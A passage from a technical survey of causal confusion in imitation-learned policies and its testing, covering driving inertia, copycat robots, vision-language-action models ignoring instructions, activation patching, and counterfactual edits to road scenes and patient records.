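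Expert queries did not help in the Atari games, and trial runs need a reward, which imitation learning is supposed to work without. The method also works best when each feature describes only one thing. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's features together, the score after expert queries fell from −140 to −165, and after trial runs from −137 to −145. All these tests used a nuisance feature that the researchers had inserted, so they already knew it was there.

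### Cars that stay stopped and robots that repeat themselves

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments with policies that drove in a simulated town using a camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed. Speed was the nuisance feature, and it was already an ordinary input, so nobody had to insert it. In the demonstrations, a stopped car nearly always stayed stopped at the next moment, so low speed was correlated with not accelerating. Some policies stopped at a red light and then failed to start again, which is called the inertia problem.

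Codevilla and colleagues counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car used no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose as they trained on more driving data. Most of the best results came from 10 hours of demonstrations rather than 50 or 100, apparently because the extra hours added more of the same common situations.

Leaving out the speed would not solve this, because the policy needs it to determine when to accelerate or brake. The team instead trained the network to estimate the speed from the camera image as well, which encouraged it to use visual signs of how fast the car should be going. Some cars still got stuck, but in a new town with new weather, this change raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets. The gains were smaller in traffic, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

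A policy that stops too often can look cautious. Codevilla and colleagues compared two policies that differed only in their random seed. One crashed into other vehicles less often, but it tended to stop when there was no danger and ran out of time more often. A test that counted only collisions would have ranked that policy higher without showing the unnecessary stops.

Wen and colleagues study a broader version, the copycat problem, in which a policy learns to repeat the expert's previous action. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can infer the previous action from its recent observations. Two successive camera frames are often enough to infer the previous action, even if it isn't given to the policy as an input.

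To detect copying, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. If the policy copies, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were in all six simulated robot tasks. In a running task called HalfCheetah, the prediction error was about three times smaller for the cloned policy than for the expert, and for a humanoid robot it was nearly forty times smaller. Policies whose actions were more predictable relative to the expert's tended to earn less reward. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same action when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah robots never started moving.

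A copycat policy keeps taking the same action even when the traffic light or the robot's balance changes, so its steadiness is a sign that the policy is faulty.

However, an action should sometimes depend on the one before it. For example, a driver in the middle of a lane change should usually finish it. Wen and colleagues therefore penalised their network only for keeping information about the previous action that it did not need for predicting the next one. This improved performance in a range of tasks.

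*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows that policies can also depend too little on the past. The researchers measured the error in predicting each action from the previous one, then divided the expert's error by the policy's. A ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions are more predictable than the expert's. Older policies that output a single best action had ratios above 1. But diffusion policies, a newer kind that generates actions by gradually refining random noise, had ratios roughly 10 to 100 times too low. Training them to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones brought the ratio close to 1 and made them succeed more often. A useful test for copying therefore compares how predictable the policy's actions are with how predictable the expert's are.

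Newer robot policies can still have trouble using past observations. In real-robot experiments, *BPP* (2026) found that adding past observations made policies worse in two of four tasks. One robot that was supposed to pick up marshmallows sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper. But policies without history also failed, because they couldn't distinguish finishing the first handful from finishing the whole task. In *WorldToken* (2026), prediction error kept falling as policies received longer histories, but the success rate was highest at a shorter length.

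Driving systems have a similar weakness. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) points out that a policy can get competitive driving scores using only the car's own motion and navigation instructions, without seeing the road. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the shortcut to designs that give the planning part of the network direct access to the car's motion, and proposes processing the scene and the car's motion in separate branches.

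### Wrong causes or unfamiliar situations?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that these failures happen but dispute the causal diagnosis. They attribute the failures to covariate shift, a difference between the mix of situations in training and the mix the policy encounters in use. Feedback causes this shift. If a policy wrongly brakes once, its next input shows that it was just braking, so it brakes again and is soon in a situation that the expert rarely or never entered.

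Small errors can therefore add up quickly. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps while it follows the expert's path. If a mistake can spoil every step after it, the expected number of bad steps can grow in proportion to T²ε. The number grows only in proportion to Tε if the policy can recover after each mistake, as it may learn to do with DAgger. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, T²ε is 10 and Tε is 0.1.

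They object to the causal account, arguing that the experiments by de Haan and colleagues contain no hidden confounder. The supposed confounder is the previous situation and action, both of which are observed. With unlimited demonstrations covering every situation and a network able to represent the expert's policy, behavioral cloning would learn the right actions. It would learn from moments when the brake light is on but the road has cleared and the driver releases the brake. In their view, real policies fail because they have too few such examples or an inadequate network.

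The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. If the brake light is the wrong input, the designer should find it and remove it. If informative moments are too rare, the designer should collect more of them or give them more weight. Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator to find out which situations the learner gets into, then giving more weight to the expert's recordings of similar ones. This can work only if the expert visited those situations at least occasionally. Otherwise, they say, someone has to ask the expert again.

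Some of the evidence favours Spencer and colleagues. They found that plain behavioral cloning did well on standard benchmarks, scoring 3,258 in Hopper compared with the expert's 3,554. They also reported reasonable results from repeating earlier experiments, including those by de Haan and colleagues, with better optimisation and different networks. Further support comes from an appendix to the original paper, which reports tests of a method that trains on the learner's own runs and pushes them to resemble the expert's. In Hopper this method learned about equally well with and without the previous action, as one would expect if the problem was a lack of practice in the learner's own situations.

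Their argument requires data that cover the situations in which the policy fails. Codevilla and colleagues' extra hours of data apparently added little variety, so the finding that inertia failures increased with more data does not necessarily count against the argument. A good driver also needs speed as an input, so a method that only sorts inputs into causes and nuisances would not be enough to prevent inertia failures.

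Spencer and colleagues concede that the causal diagnosis would be right if the expert responded to something missing from the recordings. For example, a driver might brake for a siren that no microphone recorded. The brake light would then carry information about the siren, and the policy would not learn when to start braking from more recordings of the same kind.

The dispute matters less to a tester than to a designer, because a tester can switch the brake light, leave the road unchanged, and see whether the policy relies on the light, whichever explanation is correct. But if the tester changes the car's speed instead, someone also has to decide what the correct action is at the new speed.

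### Recent remedies and whether they transfer

One recent approach uses where an expert looks to identify the relevant features. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded people's gaze as they played 15 Atari games and drove in a simulator. The network needs gaze data only during training, when it is penalised if the parts of the image that activate it most differ from the parts the person looked at.

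Training with gaze reduced the harm from displaying the previous action on the screen but did not remove it. It raised Atari scores over plain behavioral cloning by an average of 27.1% with the display and 13.0% without it. However, the policies trained with gaze still scored lower with the display than without it in 14 of the 15 games. In Phoenix, for example, they scored 2,007 with it and 3,781 without it.

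Banayeeanzade and colleagues' definition of a robust policy amounts to counterfactual invariance. A constant policy also satisfies this definition, so they train for correct actions as well. They say their method is not designed for the copycat problem. A person's gaze can show that a number in the corner of the screen is irrelevant, but it cannot show how much the next action should depend on the previous one.

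In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted the search over sets of features to a simulated robot that passes a red cube from one arm to the other. Six other cubes were always present in training. When the team removed them, an ordinary policy did much worse, although the task was the same. The new method did substantially better, and about as well as a policy trained with many random variations of the scene.

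Chen and colleagues also prove that the search does not require each feature to describe only one thing. Their theorem concerns whether the relation between the true causes and the action is uniquely determined. It does not guarantee that switching features on and off can separate the red cube from the others if the same feature responds to both. So the worse MountainCar scores with mixed features don't contradict the theorem, and mixing may still be a problem in practice.

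In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026), Guo, Dong and colleagues group the inertia and copycat problems with newer failures, such as robots that ignore their instructions, and observe that each has needed its own fix. Nobody has shown that any of these fixes transfers to another case. The general alternative is to keep asking an expert, as DAgger does, but this is expensive. They consider the underlying problem, whether one calls it causal confusion or covariate shift, "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

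Guo and colleagues add a case in which a large robot model proposes an action and a small network learns to correct it from the occasions when a human operator takes over. The small network's target is the operator's action minus the model's action. If the small network receives the model's action as an input, it can subtract that action exactly, but it still has to learn the operator's whole action from the images. Guo and colleagues prove that the correction task is then equivalent to behavioral cloning of the operator, however much data there is.

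In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. The small network lowered this to 40% when it received the large model's action, and raised it to 95% when it received only the size of the proposed movement. The theorem alone doesn't explain the drop, because a good enough clone of the operator would also do the task well. Guo and colleagues say that a small network cannot learn to imitate the operator that well from a handful of takeovers. This explanation, limited data and a limited network, is close to the one Spencer and colleagues give for the older failures. But the practical remedy was to remove the misleading input, as the causal view recommends.

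## Robots that carry out the same task whatever the instruction says

A vision-language-action model is a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a network that can already answer questions about pictures, then train it by imitation learning, so causal confusion is a risk here too. A driving policy always has much the same job, but these models are supposed to do whatever the user asks, so the instruction is an intended feature.

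Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves groceries, bowls and other objects around a table. Researchers usually report results for four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see. Many models succeed more than 90% of the time.

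### A small drop after rewording

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered these tasks in seven ways and tested ten models. One of the best, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 97.1% of the time on the original tasks. Its success rate fell to 59.7% when they moved the camera and to 37.2% when they changed the arm's starting pose, but rewording the instruction lowered it only to 81.5%. Some of the rewording was drastic, such as replacing "plate" with "the flat surface used for holding food". A model that copes with such rewording would seem to understand language well.

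Fei and colleagues considered three hypotheses: the model understands the instruction, it picks out a few keywords, or it largely ignores the instruction and relies on visual input. The table shows what to expect under each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Keywords replaced | Instruction left blank | Instruction names another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the instruction | succeeds | probably fails | picks up the new object |
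| Matches keywords | fails | probably fails | picks up the new object |
| Goes by the scene | succeeds | succeeds | picks up the old object |

They thought keyword matching was unlikely because the model still did well when some of their rewordings replaced the keywords. They then gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success rate on the Object suite hardly changed, so the model did not need the instruction there. But a model could follow instructions when it has them and rely on the scene when it has none, so this test does not show that the model ignores the instructions it is given.

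The changed-target test gives clearer evidence of whether a robot follows the instruction. Fei and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and success fell almost to zero. A robot could also fail because it couldn't interpret the new request, but in nearly all the recordings they examined, it carried out the scene's original task. When they asked for butter, for example, it put the alphabet soup in the basket.

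Fei and colleagues conclude that almost all the models ignore their instructions, but their results do not support so broad a claim. The older OpenVLA model's success rate fell from 76.5% to 26.8% when they reworded the instructions, whereas a model that ignored them would have scored the same. The average for OpenVLA-OFT also does not show how much its results vary between suites. In the finished benchmark, it succeeded on 99.0% of the reworded Object tasks but only 53.2% of the reworded Goal tasks.

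Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a similar pattern with blank instructions. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96% of the time on Object, 58% on Spatial and 12% on Goal. All ten Goal tasks take place in the same scene, so a robot that always did the same task would succeed 10% of the time. OpenVLA-OFT therefore does use the instruction in Goal, where the scene alone doesn't show which task to do. The 12% figure is hard to reconcile with the results of Fei and colleagues, who had reported a significant drop only on Long.

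### Nonsense instructions and missing objects

In one task that Zhou and colleagues tested, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the instruction with random letters such as "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm made nearly the same movement as before. When they put a can of alphabet soup in place of the bottle, it picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, it closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

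An instruction made of random letters has no correct response, although doing nothing would be sensible. The missing bottle is a clearer case, because the robot acts as before even though the right action has changed. These are individual demonstrations, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

Zhou and colleagues tested moved objects more systematically, gradually shifting the target from its usual position. OpenVLA and π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, failed every time once the shift exceeded about 0.2 simulator units. The newer π0.5 reached that point at about 0.4.

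They also found a model that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when one instruction asked for both. They attribute this to memorised fragments of movement. It could also be a failure to plan, since the model had never had to join the two tasks.

### When the scene gives the task away

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a robot can perform without ever receiving an instruction by comparing a model trained on images alone with an ordinary version. RoboCasa, in the first row, is a separate benchmark of simulated household tasks.

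| Tasks | Trained with instructions | Trained on images only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

A policy that has never seen an instruction gets 99.6% on Object, so a high score there cannot show that another policy uses its instructions. On Goal, however, the ordinary model could not get its 97.4% without using them.

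Lian and colleagues trace the problem to how people collect robot data. An operator typically repeats one task many times in a fixed scene, so the scene gives the task away. Write ℓ for the instruction, v for the image and a for the action. The information that the instruction and the action share, once the image is known, has an upper limit:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If every scene has only one task, this uncertainty is zero, and the instructions in the training data add no information about the action beyond what the image already provides. If one scene has ten equally common tasks, the uncertainty is about 3.32 bits, and a policy needs the instruction to choose among them.

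Their remedy adds a training term that rewards the model when its internal representation of the action helps predict the instruction better than the image alone does. This raised the success rate on another benchmark, SimplerEnv, from 55.2% to 66.5%. But by the same inequality, the term has nothing to reward when the scene already determines the task.

A policy may follow its instructions in one kind of scene and ignore them in another. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, trained a single policy on scenes where only language identified the task and scenes where the layout identified it, then swapped the instructions. The policy carried out the new instruction in 98% of trials in the first kind of scene and 0% in the second. It had learned to follow instructions only where training had made them necessary. The effect was weaker in π0.5, which obeyed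 the swapped instruction 28% of the time when the layout identified the task and completed neither task 42% of the time.

Xie and Alanwar also found the reverse case. They fine-tuned a policy on images containing a visual tag that identified the task in every frame, and the policy never learned to use the tag. The tag was redundant because the policy could already fit the data using the instruction. So when images and language both identify the task, a policy doesn't always rely on the images.

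### Datasets that do not overlap

Collecting more data may not help if each new scene comes with its own task. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, which has over a million robot episodes from many separately collected datasets. They found that each dataset varied little and that the datasets looked very different from one another, which they call fragmentation. A policy can then recognise the dataset from the background or camera angle and guess the task from that. Three policies trained on this collection picked up a coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from a different part of the collection.

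Xing and colleagues measure the link between a relevant factor u, such as the object to pick up, and an irrelevant one v, such as the camera's viewpoint. They use normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally large datasets that share no values of either factor, it is

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within each dataset. With one object and one viewpoint per dataset, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common objects and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. However, the viewpoint still identifies the dataset with certainty. Only overlap between the datasets can change that.

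Researchers fine-tuned π0 on a real robot arm, using one object filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B, then tested it with the pairings swapped. The robot tended to perform the task paired with the viewpoint in training and succeeded only 20% of the time. When they added a third object to the training data, filmed from both viewpoints to link the two datasets, success rose to 75% and the viewpoint no longer led the robot to perform the wrong task.

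The formulas help explain why this works. If the third object makes up half the demonstrations from each viewpoint, the normalised mutual information falls from 1 to 0.4. More importantly, H(ℓ | v) rises from 0 to 1 bit, because a robot that sees viewpoint A still has two possible tasks and must read the instruction to choose. Xing and colleagues also generated artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint, which raised success to 55%.

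They mainly recommend varying both relevant and irrelevant factors within each dataset, while keeping the two independent, and making the datasets overlap. The wrong kind of diversity can hurt performance. In simulation, when they increased the viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, a small model's success on new combinations dropped to zero. Where a factor is hard to vary properly, they suggest holding it fixed. They did not identify which correlations policies trained on the full collection rely on.

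### One word, from 100% to 2%

Inattention to language may not fully explain these results, because Watts and Cui (2026) found in *Rephrase Before You Act* that a single change of wording can also have far too much effect. In one LIBERO task, π0.5 succeeded every time with "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate". Elsewhere, replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 percentage points. In another experiment, changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 points.

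Watts and Cui compared pairs of instructions that differed by one edit but described the same task. On tasks included in π0.5's fine-tuning, 44% of the pairs gave significantly different success rates. On other tasks the figure was 5%, about what chance alone could produce at their significance threshold. Deliberately convoluted wording similarly cut success from 97% to 47% on the fine-tuning tasks but made no measurable difference on the others, where success was already only about 50%. They suggest that the policy responds to language only where it has been trained to.

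The choice of tasks therefore explains part of the apparent conflict with LIBERO-Plus. A robot can ignore any rewording if the scene has only one task, but rewording can greatly reduce success when the robot needs the instruction to know which task to do. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested rewording on the Goal tasks, which all share a scene. Success fell from 98.2% to 46.8% for VLA-Adapter, from 72.0% to 4.5% for the small model SmolVLA, and from 93.0% to 73.6% for π0.5.

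A robot can also ignore changes in meaning and overreact to changes in wording in the same scene. For example, a robot might compare each instruction with the sentences from its training and carry out the task of the closest match, provided the match is close enough. If its training included "put the bowl on the plate", it moves the bowl even when told "Do not put the bowl on the plate", because the two sentences are worded so similarly. It does nothing useful when told "Set the basin down on the dish", which means nearly the same thing as the training sentence but shares few of its words. The robot fails both the sensitivity test and the invariance test because it measures closeness in wording instead of meaning.

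Real models don't fit these cases exactly, but π0.5 makes the first of these mistakes. When Grant and colleagues told it not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% when they asked for it normally. In one of Watts and Cui's tasks, "fire up the stove" always worked but "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time, so similarity to everyday phrasing doesn't explain every result.

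Watts and Cui's remedy is to have a language model rewrite each instruction before the robot receives it, following rules based on which phrasings worked in earlier trials. This raised π0.5's success on practised tasks from 93.6% to 97.8%. The rewriting makes the robot easier to use but doesn't improve how well the policy itself interprets instructions.

### What activation patching adds

When a robot fails on a reworded instruction, its behaviour does not reveal whether the network lost track of the task or still represented the task but failed to act on it. Activation patching can help to distinguish these. The researcher stores the activations from a run on the original instruction, then inserts those from one layer into a run on an altered instruction with the same images. The effect of that layer is

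M(altered instruction, one layer patched) − M(altered instruction),

where M is some measure of the output. Suppose M is the error in the predicted movement, and altering the instruction raises it from 0.1 to 0.5. If patching one layer brings it back down to 0.2, the effect is −0.3, and that layer carries much of the influence of the change.

Yin and Zhang used a version of this on VLA-Adapter. They ran the model on reworded instructions but replaced the language features entering its last action block with those from the original wording. The robot's success rate rose from 60% to 96%. They had already found that, among ten tasks, the movement predicted from a reworded instruction was closest to that of the correct task 67.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Much of the information about the task had therefore survived the rewording, but in a form that the part of the network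 that produces movements could not use reliably.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) applied patching to π0.5 and to GR00T N1.7, a robot model from NVIDIA. It used 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and altered the instructions in five ways. Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and even more strongly to reversed directions, such as "right" instead of "left". They reacted much less to synonyms and more general words. They also reacted little when the instruction named an object that was not in the scene, although this makes the task impossible. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym.

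The strong reactions rule out the claim that these models ignore language, but they do not show that the models understand it. Wulff and Cangelosi always measured the error against the original demonstration. If the demonstration goes left and the altered instruction says "right", the error rises whether the model correctly predicts a movement to the right or predicts something useless. They write that their experiments test whether and where language influences the action, "not whether it is interpreted correctly". To test interpretation, they suggest letting the robot act on the altered instructions, or comparing its movements with what the new instruction requires.

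Much of the layer-by-layer analysis relies on attribution patching, which saves computing time by estimating the effect of each patch from gradients. The estimates correlated closely with true activation patching for GR00T N1.7 (r = 0.95), but hardly at all for π0.5 (r = 0.09). For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects with opposite signs. The estimates therefore don't reliably show where π0.5 processes its instructions.

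Patching can also make a policy seem to ignore where objects are. Grant and colleagues recorded activations while π0.5 did one task and inserted them while it faced another. In simulation, it followed the recorded task's movements 99.6% of the time. In tests on a real arm, they then moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm. With the inserted activations, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. Without them, the same policy went to the new position. The experiment shows that these activations can fix where the arm goes, but it doesn't show that the policy normally ignores where things are.

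### Going to where the object used to be

A robot that changes its action when the instruction changes may still not be looking for the named object. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five Object tasks by moving the requested object or asking for a different object in the same scene. It recorded where the gripper first closed instead of scoring success.

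When the instruction named a different object, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA still went to the location used in the scene's original task. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 responded to the new instruction, but they went to where the requested object had been in its own training scene, not to where it was now. A tester who checked only whether the movement had changed would have passed the last three models.

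SmolVLA also shows why failure on a blank instruction is weak evidence that a policy understands instructions. In Grant and colleagues' tests, it succeeded in none of 500 Object trials without an instruction, compared with 89.2% with the correct one. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the content of the instruction hardly affected where its arm went. If the two trained versions are alike, SmolVLA needs an instruction but makes little use of its content. It may fail without one because the empty input is unfamiliar, like the Pong screen with only one paddle.

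Zhang and colleagues then examined how the instruction affects the movements of π0.5, which reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials by their stricter count. The instruction can act by two routes. One passes through the network's representation of the image, where it helps to locate the named object, and the other goes directly to the part that produces movements. Successful reaches fell from 29 to 0 when the researchers blocked the route through the image, and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route. So the model could sometimes use the object's real position, but the direct route often sent the arm to the remembered position instead.

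In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead the arm to the same place there, so tests in those scenes cannot show which one the policy relies on. Zhang and colleagues also strengthened the route through the image and weakened the direct one while the model ran, without retraining it. On a larger set of trials with moved objects, this raised the rate of reaching the right object from 22.0% to 52.6% and the rate of completing the task from 16.6% to 40.8%.

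## Editing road scenes and patient records to see what matters

When a tester moves the object a robot has to pick up, the arm should clearly go somewhere else. It is much less obvious which details of a busy street or a patient's file should affect a decision. Someone has to settle that before an unchanged decision can count for or against the model.

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, did this for forecasting models, which predict how road users will move over the next few seconds. They had each model predict the path of the Waymo self-driving car that made each recording. People marked the road users that mattered to that car. The researchers then deleted the others and checked whether the forecast changed.

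### Marking and deleting road users

Labellers watched 20-second scenes and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as relevant if even one of them marked it. This threshold was deliberately cautious, because if the labellers missed a cyclist who mattered, the test would penalise a model for rightly changing its forecast when the cyclist was removed. On average, 13% of the road users in a scene counted as relevant, and 24% of the relevant ones were marked by only one labeller.

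The same caution applies to a test that deletes the relevant road users and expects the forecast to change. Some road users counted as relevant on a single vote may not have mattered, in which case an unchanged forecast would be correct.

Each model proposes six possible paths. Its error is the average distance between the path the car took and the closest of the six. Deleting every irrelevant road user raised the average error of one model, MultiPath++, only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But its error fell in 43% of scenes, so the increases and decreases largely cancelled out. Roelofs and colleagues therefore measured the size of the change in each scene, whether the error rose or fell. For MultiPath++ the change averaged 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of its original error. Across all the models, the average change ranged from 25% to 38% of the original error.

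They made four kinds of deletion. The table gives the average change in error over six trained models.

| Road users deleted | Average change in error |
|---|---|
| All irrelevant ones | 0.131 m |
| As many irrelevant ones as there are relevant ones | 0.051 m |
| All stationary ones | 0.089 m |
| All relevant ones | 0.145 m |

The last row checks whether the models respond to relevant road users at all. They do. The change is hardly larger than in the first row, but that comparison is unfair because it involved deleting far more irrelevant road users than relevant ones. When equal numbers were deleted, deleting relevant road users changed the error nearly three times as much as deleting irrelevant ones.

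Even in this comparison, relevant road users were closer to the car, at 28.4 metres on average compared with 49.4 metres for road users in general. A model that simply gave more weight to nearby objects could produce the same pattern without distinguishing a cyclist in the lane from a parked car beside it.

Like Wulff and Cangelosi's measurements on robot models, the check cannot show that the forecasts changed correctly, because it still compares them with the original recording. If the real driver braked for a cyclist who is then edited out of the scene, a model that correctly predicts no braking gets a larger error.

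Roelofs and colleagues also compared each model's forecasts before and after a deletion, without using the recorded path. On this measure a model called Wayformer changed least when irrelevant road users vanished, which looks like a point in its favour. But it also changed least when relevant ones vanished, so they concluded that it was less sensitive to deletions in general. (The measure uses only the closest pair of paths from the two forecasts, so it can miss changes in the other paths.)

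### When several deletions add up

Two pedestrians are standing in front of a car. If either one leaves, the car still has to wait, but if both leave, it can go. In symbols, let f(X) be the correct path in scene X. Then

f(X without A) = f(X) and f(X without B) = f(X)

do not imply that f(X without A and B) = f(X). A labeller who asks of each pedestrian "would the driver do the same without this one?" could mark both as irrelevant. The instruction to include doubtful cases should prevent the plainest mistakes of this kind, but it is harder to judge the combined effect of a dozen people on a pavement.

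In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) raised this objection and tested it in a simulator of walking pedestrians. They could rerun a scene without one of the people and measure that person's effect directly. When they removed more than two neighbours at once, each of whom had almost no effect individually, the pedestrian under study often took a different path. They did not measure how often this happens with the human labels for Waymo's scenes.

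Their other objection concerns indirect effects. Roelofs and colleagues did not expect labellers to trace chains of influence. In a queue of cars, for example, the labellers would mark only the one directly in front of the self-driving car. But if the car at the head of the queue has just braked, the one directly in front will probably brake soon. Deleting the car at the head removes that warning, so a good forecast ought to change.

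Rahimi and colleagues trained six forecasting models on the simulated scenes and compared each model's estimate of a single person's effect with the true effect. The average error ranged from 0.024 to 0.049 for people who had no effect and from 0.330 to 0.723 for people who had a direct effect. They conclude that such models are already fairly robust to irrelevant people and that the greater problem is underestimating the effect of relevant ones.

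The second conclusion is better supported than the first. A person counted as irrelevant only if their true effect was below 0.02. A model that ignored everybody would therefore have an average error below 0.02 for irrelevant people, which is better than any of the six models achieved, and would do badly only on the people who mattered.

### Changing a patient's record

*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) starts with changes that should alter the decision. It uses 224 cases from tumour boards, which are meetings where specialists agree on a patient's cancer treatment. Six language models recommended treatments from the original record and again from an altered one.

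Turk wrote down in advance how the advice should change. For example, some breast cancers have high levels of a protein called HER2, which certain drugs target. If the record changes from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, the model should stop recommending those drugs. It scores 1 if it drops all of them, 0.5 if it drops some or only hedges in its reasoning, and 0 if it still recommends them. Another language model assigns the scores, and their average is the Causal Sensitivity Score.

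| Change to the record | Altered cases | Scores of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Biomarker result, such as HER2, reversed | 129 | 0.326 to 0.523 |
| Failed earlier treatment added | 269 | 0.582 to 0.868 |
| Mentions of a biomarker deleted | 80 | 0.225 to 0.406 |
| Past surgery added or removed | 306 | 0.039 to 0.172 |
| Stage of the cancer changed | 5 | 0.300 to 1.000 |

A more conventional rubric score measures how well a model's advice on the original record matches the advice the experts agreed on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored 0.575 on it, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a Causal Sensitivity Score of 0.394 and fully updated its advice in 32.8% of cases, while GPT-5.4 had a score of 0.309 and did so in 21.3%. Grok 4.20 had the lowest rubric score, 0.480, but the highest Causal Sensitivity Score, 0.473. Models that ranked higher on one score tended to rank lower on the other, although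 with only six models that could easily be chance (p = 0.36).

Many of the unchanged recommendations in the surgery results may have been sensible, even though it matters a great deal whether a surgeon has already removed the tumour. Turk's software altered the records by searching for set phrases, so it could delete the entry for an operation while later notes still described the patient as "post-op". A careful reader would then assume that the entry was missing by mistake. The software could also add a curative operation to the record of a patient whose cancer had already spread. In such cases the original and altered records are not a proper counterfactual pair, because the edit changes one fact without changing its consequences.

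Three medical professionals checked 100 of the altered cases, and at least one of them flagged 37 as medically incoherent, including 29 of the 49 surgery cases. Turk reports that the low surgery scores persist in the coherent cases, but the sample has only 20 coherent surgery cases, spread over six models. The scoring rule gave no credit to a model that identified the contradiction and left its advice unchanged.

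One comparison is less affected by this problem because it uses the same 100 surgery cases twice. In the second round, the models looked up sections of the record with a tool instead of receiving it all at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.070 to 0.273, and four other models also improved. GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.050, although it looked up much the same sections as the others, so it had access to the altered information but mostly failed to act on it. The prompts and the layout of the record also changed between rounds, so the tool may not explain all of the other models' improvement.

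### Who decides what should matter?

Turk alone wrote the rules for correct advice, and no oncologist had reviewed them. If a rule is wrong, a model that ignores the edit for good reasons gets a zero. For *MEDEQUALQA* (2025), by contrast, board-certified physicians marked the shortest passages that decide the answer to each medical question, such as "left clavicle crepitus". The researchers then changed the patient's pronouns and left those passages unchanged.

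Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, avoided most of the judgement by making edits so drastic that the right answer is rarely in doubt. Many language tasks ask how two texts are related, for example whether one follows from the other. They replaced one text with a random one from another pair, so that the answer should become "no relation". They checked 50 of the new pairs by hand in each of ten datasets, and the expected change was right in 92% to 100% of them. However, such a test finds only gross inattention. A model can detect that a paragraph about pandas is unrelated to a question about retailers and still miss a change to one decisive word.

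Experts also have to judge each case separately, because a feature such as the patient's gender is irrelevant to many diagnoses and decisive for others.

### Compared with a paraphrase

Editing a feature that everyone agrees should not matter can change a model's answer even if the model did not respond to that feature. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where it was clinically irrelevant, and recorded how often two versions of the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed their diagnosis. For comparison, they also paraphrased one sentence in each question, changing about as many words as the gender swap had.

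| Model | Changed after gender swap | Changed after paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% (about 137 questions) | 14.1% (about 130) | 0.8 points (about 7) |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% (about 68) | 6.0% (about 55) | 1.4 points (about 13) |

Editing the patient's gender changed the smaller model's diagnosis in 137 cases, and a paraphrase of the same length (middle column) changed it in 130. Without that comparison, one would attribute all 137 changes to gender. The difference of seven could easily be chance (p = 0.27). For the larger model, the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.038) but small.

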